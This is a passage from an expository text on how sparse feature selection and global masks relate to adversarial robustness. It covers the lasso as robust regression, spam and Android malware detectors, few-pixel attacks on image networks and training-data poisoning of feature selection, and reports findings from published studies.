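| Attack | Fall in score, (4, 0, 0, 0) | Fall in score, (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature moves by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One feature moves by 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Two features move by 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All four features move by 1 | 4 | 4 |

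Both models have an L1 size of 4, so an L1 penalty doesn't favour either. An L0 penalty favours the first, which uses one feature instead of four, and a squared penalty favours the second (4 compared with 16).

The sparse model does have an advantage if the attacker can't change its one feature. An attacker who controls only the last three features can't change the sparse model's score, but can lower the other model's score by 3. A smaller global mask removes some of the inputs through which anyone could influence the model and concentrates influence in the rest. It therefore helps if the attacker can change only the inputs it drops, but can hurt if the attacker can change those it keeps.

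In the running example, suppose someone can see each photograph's columns and flip one of them. A model that uses only the hump goes from 80% accuracy to 0%. A model that follows the majority of the three core cues goes from 89.6% to 51.2%, because all three cues now have to be right before the attack. If the table contained three separate measurements of each core cue, the majority of all nine columns would be right 89.6% of the time with or without the flip. Six of those columns are redundant, so a size penalty would remove them. (They protect the model only against changes to the record. Someone who disguised the hump itself would alter all three measurements of it.)

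### The lasso as robust regression

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso is the exact solution to a worst-case problem. Let X be the table of training features and y the list of labels. Before we fit the weights, an adversary may add a list of numbers δⱼ to each column j, as long as the length of that list (the square root of its sum of squares) is at most cⱼ. For any weights w, the greatest length the list of errors can then have is

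‖y − Xw‖ + c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + …

Disturbing column j adds −wⱼδⱼ to the errors, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so the adversary can't exceed this value. The adversary reaches it by pointing every disturbance along the existing errors, with signs chosen so that all the contributions add up. If every column has the same limit c, choosing the weights to minimise this expression gives the lasso, except that the lasso squares the error, which changes the value of λ that corresponds to each solution.

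The penalty strength therefore corresponds to an amount of noise. With 200 photographs, a limit of 1 lets the adversary change every entry in a column by about 0.07, or a single entry by 1.

Xu and colleagues also used this result to explain why the lasso drops features. It can drop a feature if some allowed disturbance would make that feature irrelevant. If the columns of the running example are coded as +1 and −1, and there are 200 photographs, a disturbance of length about 1 is typically enough to remove a coin-toss column's chance correlation with the label. Removing the hump's correlation takes about 8.5, and removing the background's in the 85% version takes about 9.9. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* describes the features that the lasso keeps as the most stable, but this is stability under small disturbances of the training table, and by that measure pasture is more stable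 than the hump.

Other limits on the adversary lead to other penalties. If the lengths of the disturbances can add up to at most c, the adversary does the most harm by putting the whole disturbance into the column with the largest weight, and the penalty becomes c times that weight. This corresponds to an attack on a few features. Penalising the largest weight tends to make all the weights equally large, so the best defence against such an attack is nearly the opposite of a small mask.

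Later work on linear models mostly studied small changes to every input feature. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) makes images of handwritten digits sparse before classifying them. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) treats adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs altered to raise its loss, as an alternative to the lasso.

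### Even weights against spam and malware

Spammers and malware authors usually want to change as few features as possible. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested how well classifiers trained with different penalties withstand such changes. The researchers used support vector machines, linear classifiers trained to leave a wide margin between two classes. One task was to recognise spam from 200 words, and the other was to recognise malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords. They trained each model on 500 examples and gave the simulated attacker all its weights. The attacker could add or remove words in an email but only add keywords to a PDF, since removing them might break the file.

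The classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. Mixing that penalty with an L1 penalty gave a reasonably secure classifier with far fewer non-zero weights, so some sparsity is compatible with security. Demontis and colleagues also altered a handwritten 9 until the classifiers classified it as an 8. Classifiers trained with either of the two penalties that include the largest weight were more robust to large changes to a few pixels, while those trained with an ordinary squared penalty, alone or mixed with L1, were more robust to slight changes to many pixels.

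*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect in Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware. The detector used 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The paper compared the standard detector, which has a squared penalty, with a version that also caps the size of every weight. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps, the standard detector's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while the capped detector's fell to that level only after 15 changes. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in the capped one. Without an attack, the cap made detection only slightly worse. The comparison doesn't include an L1 penalty, so it shows the benefit of spreading weight more evenly but doesn't measure the harm from sparse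 weights.

One of the most frequent changes in the attack on the standard detector was adding a request for permission to use stored credentials. Only 0.05% of the malware requested this permission, so the detector counted it as evidence that an app was harmless. Adding a permission doesn't interfere with what the malware does, so the attacker can easily exploit this cue.

An engineer could respond by masking features that are easy to manipulate. The same experiments included a capped detector that used only the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components. Attackers can add entries to this file but can't remove the ones their malware needs. However, this detector performed significantly worse than the others even without an attack.

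### Attacks on neural networks

In a neural network, the slope of the loss with respect to each input acts like a weight. A small change of up to ε in every pixel can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that training ResNet18 against such changes lowered this sum and brought more of the slopes close to 0. Training against changes with a limited sum of squares did not make the slopes sparser, and neither did a squared penalty on the weights. These findings are roughly what the lasso result would suggest.

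Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, tested sparsity as a defence against deliberate manipulation. They summarised pictures of handwritten digits with 100 to 200 weighted sums of pixels, called components, and trained a small network on these. In the sparse version, each component used about 5% of the pixels. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.1 in a single step, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to guessing with ordinary ones.

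To see why, suppose a component gives equal weight to every pixel it uses, and its squared weights add up to 1. Its absolute weights then add up to 6.2 if it uses 39 of the 784 pixels and 28 if it uses them all, so a small change to every pixel moves the sparse component 4.5 times less than the dense one. But a large change to one pixel that the sparse component uses moves it 4.5 times more, and Steunou and colleagues did not test attacks limited to a few pixels. Their components also differ from a global mask because 200 of them together can use every pixel.

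*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that change only a few pixels. The table gives the accuracy under attack of three image networks with different kinds of adversarial training.

| Network trained against | 5 pixels changed | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Changes with a limited sum of squares | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
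| Changes to a few pixels | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 19.7% |

Training against small changes everywhere gave the least protection of the three, as the linear theory predicts. It still gave some, since an ordinary network was down to 0.7% after only eight pixels changed. The networks also differ in design, so the type of training may not explain all the differences between the rows.

Random masks can protect against attacks that change only a few pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) mentions defences that delete random parts of the input, make a prediction from each damaged copy and combine the results, which can guarantee that a limited attack fails. Suppose each copy keeps a random 5% of the pixels. An attacker who changes five pixels can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them, about 23%. If more than 73% of the copies voted for the leading answer, the attack can't overturn it. Although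 each prediction uses few pixels, any one pixel can affect only about 5% of the predictions. If the mask kept the same 5% of pixels every time, the attacker could target those pixels.

Masks on weights and internal features have given mixed results. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), networks with 80% of their weights removed resisted attacks better than complete networks at nearly every attack strength on two image collections. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) warns that the robustness of sparse networks drops sharply when they become very sparse. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that attacks built for a language model succeeded 0.9% of the time after researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 11 active features, and 21.2% of the time with 310. The attacks targeted the original model, so these results are weaker evidence about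 an attacker who knows the autoencoder is there.

*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with feature selection. It trains LassoNet partly on inputs altered in the most harmful direction, on the assumption that some spurious cues are especially sensitive to small changes. The pasture cue in the running example is not especially sensitive, as the lasso calculation showed. On coloured digits under a shift, the method raised accuracy from 47.3% to 51.7% with almost the same number of features. The standard deviations over five runs were 4.9 and 2.7 points, so the gain could be chance. In a lung cancer screening task, the method did better than ordinary LassoNet with about 250 features but slightly worse with about 120. This comparison is also weak because the test set contained only about 17 of the 87 samples.

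### Tampering with the training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can influence which features the model keeps. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tried this on malicious PDF files in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, again with 114 keyword counts. They started with 300 training examples and added harmful ones. For each one they added, they calculated how changing its keyword counts would affect the retrained model, then moved the counts in the direction that raised the error.

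When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the lasso's error rate rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and a mixture of L1 and squared penalties did only slightly better. The lasso's choice of keywords changed much sooner. With less than 5% harmful data (at most 15 files), it shared only slightly more keywords with the original choice than the eight or so that two random sets of 30 have in common. Ridge regression's ranking of the keywords was more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads its weights more evenly, which reduces the influence of each training example.

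This is consistent with the robustness that Xu and colleagues proved, which covers limited changes to the features of existing examples, whereas this attacker adds new examples with chosen features. Xu and colleagues also proved that removing a single training example can move all the lasso's weight from one set of duplicate columns to another.

Keeping the training data secret may not help much. In the PDF experiments, an attacker who had only a different sample from the same source did about as much damage as one who had the training data. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that secrecy can matter in some problems. In its construction, a few harmful examples could make the lasso select one particular unselected feature, but the attacker has to see the data to find out which one. In the PDF data, the vulnerable keywords were probably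 much the same from sample to sample.

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared four ways of reducing the number of features, using five kinds of classifier on malware data. None of the four improved robustness in every case. The two that helped most consistently were ranking features by how much accuracy drops when their values are shuffled and ranking them by how much information each carries about the label. Repeatedly removing the least important feature often reduced robustness. For decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, feature reduction made little difference to attacks on the training data. Those attacks flipped labels or planted a faint pattern in many features. Unlike the attacks by Xiao and colleagues, they did not target the selection step.

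The attack on the test data added the same number to every feature. In a linear model, this shifts the score by that number times the sum of the weights, so positive and negative weights partly cancel. The attack is therefore weaker than one that shifts each feature by the same amount but in whichever direction does the most harm. It also doesn't test whether a model that uses fewer features is easier to fool by changing one or two of them.
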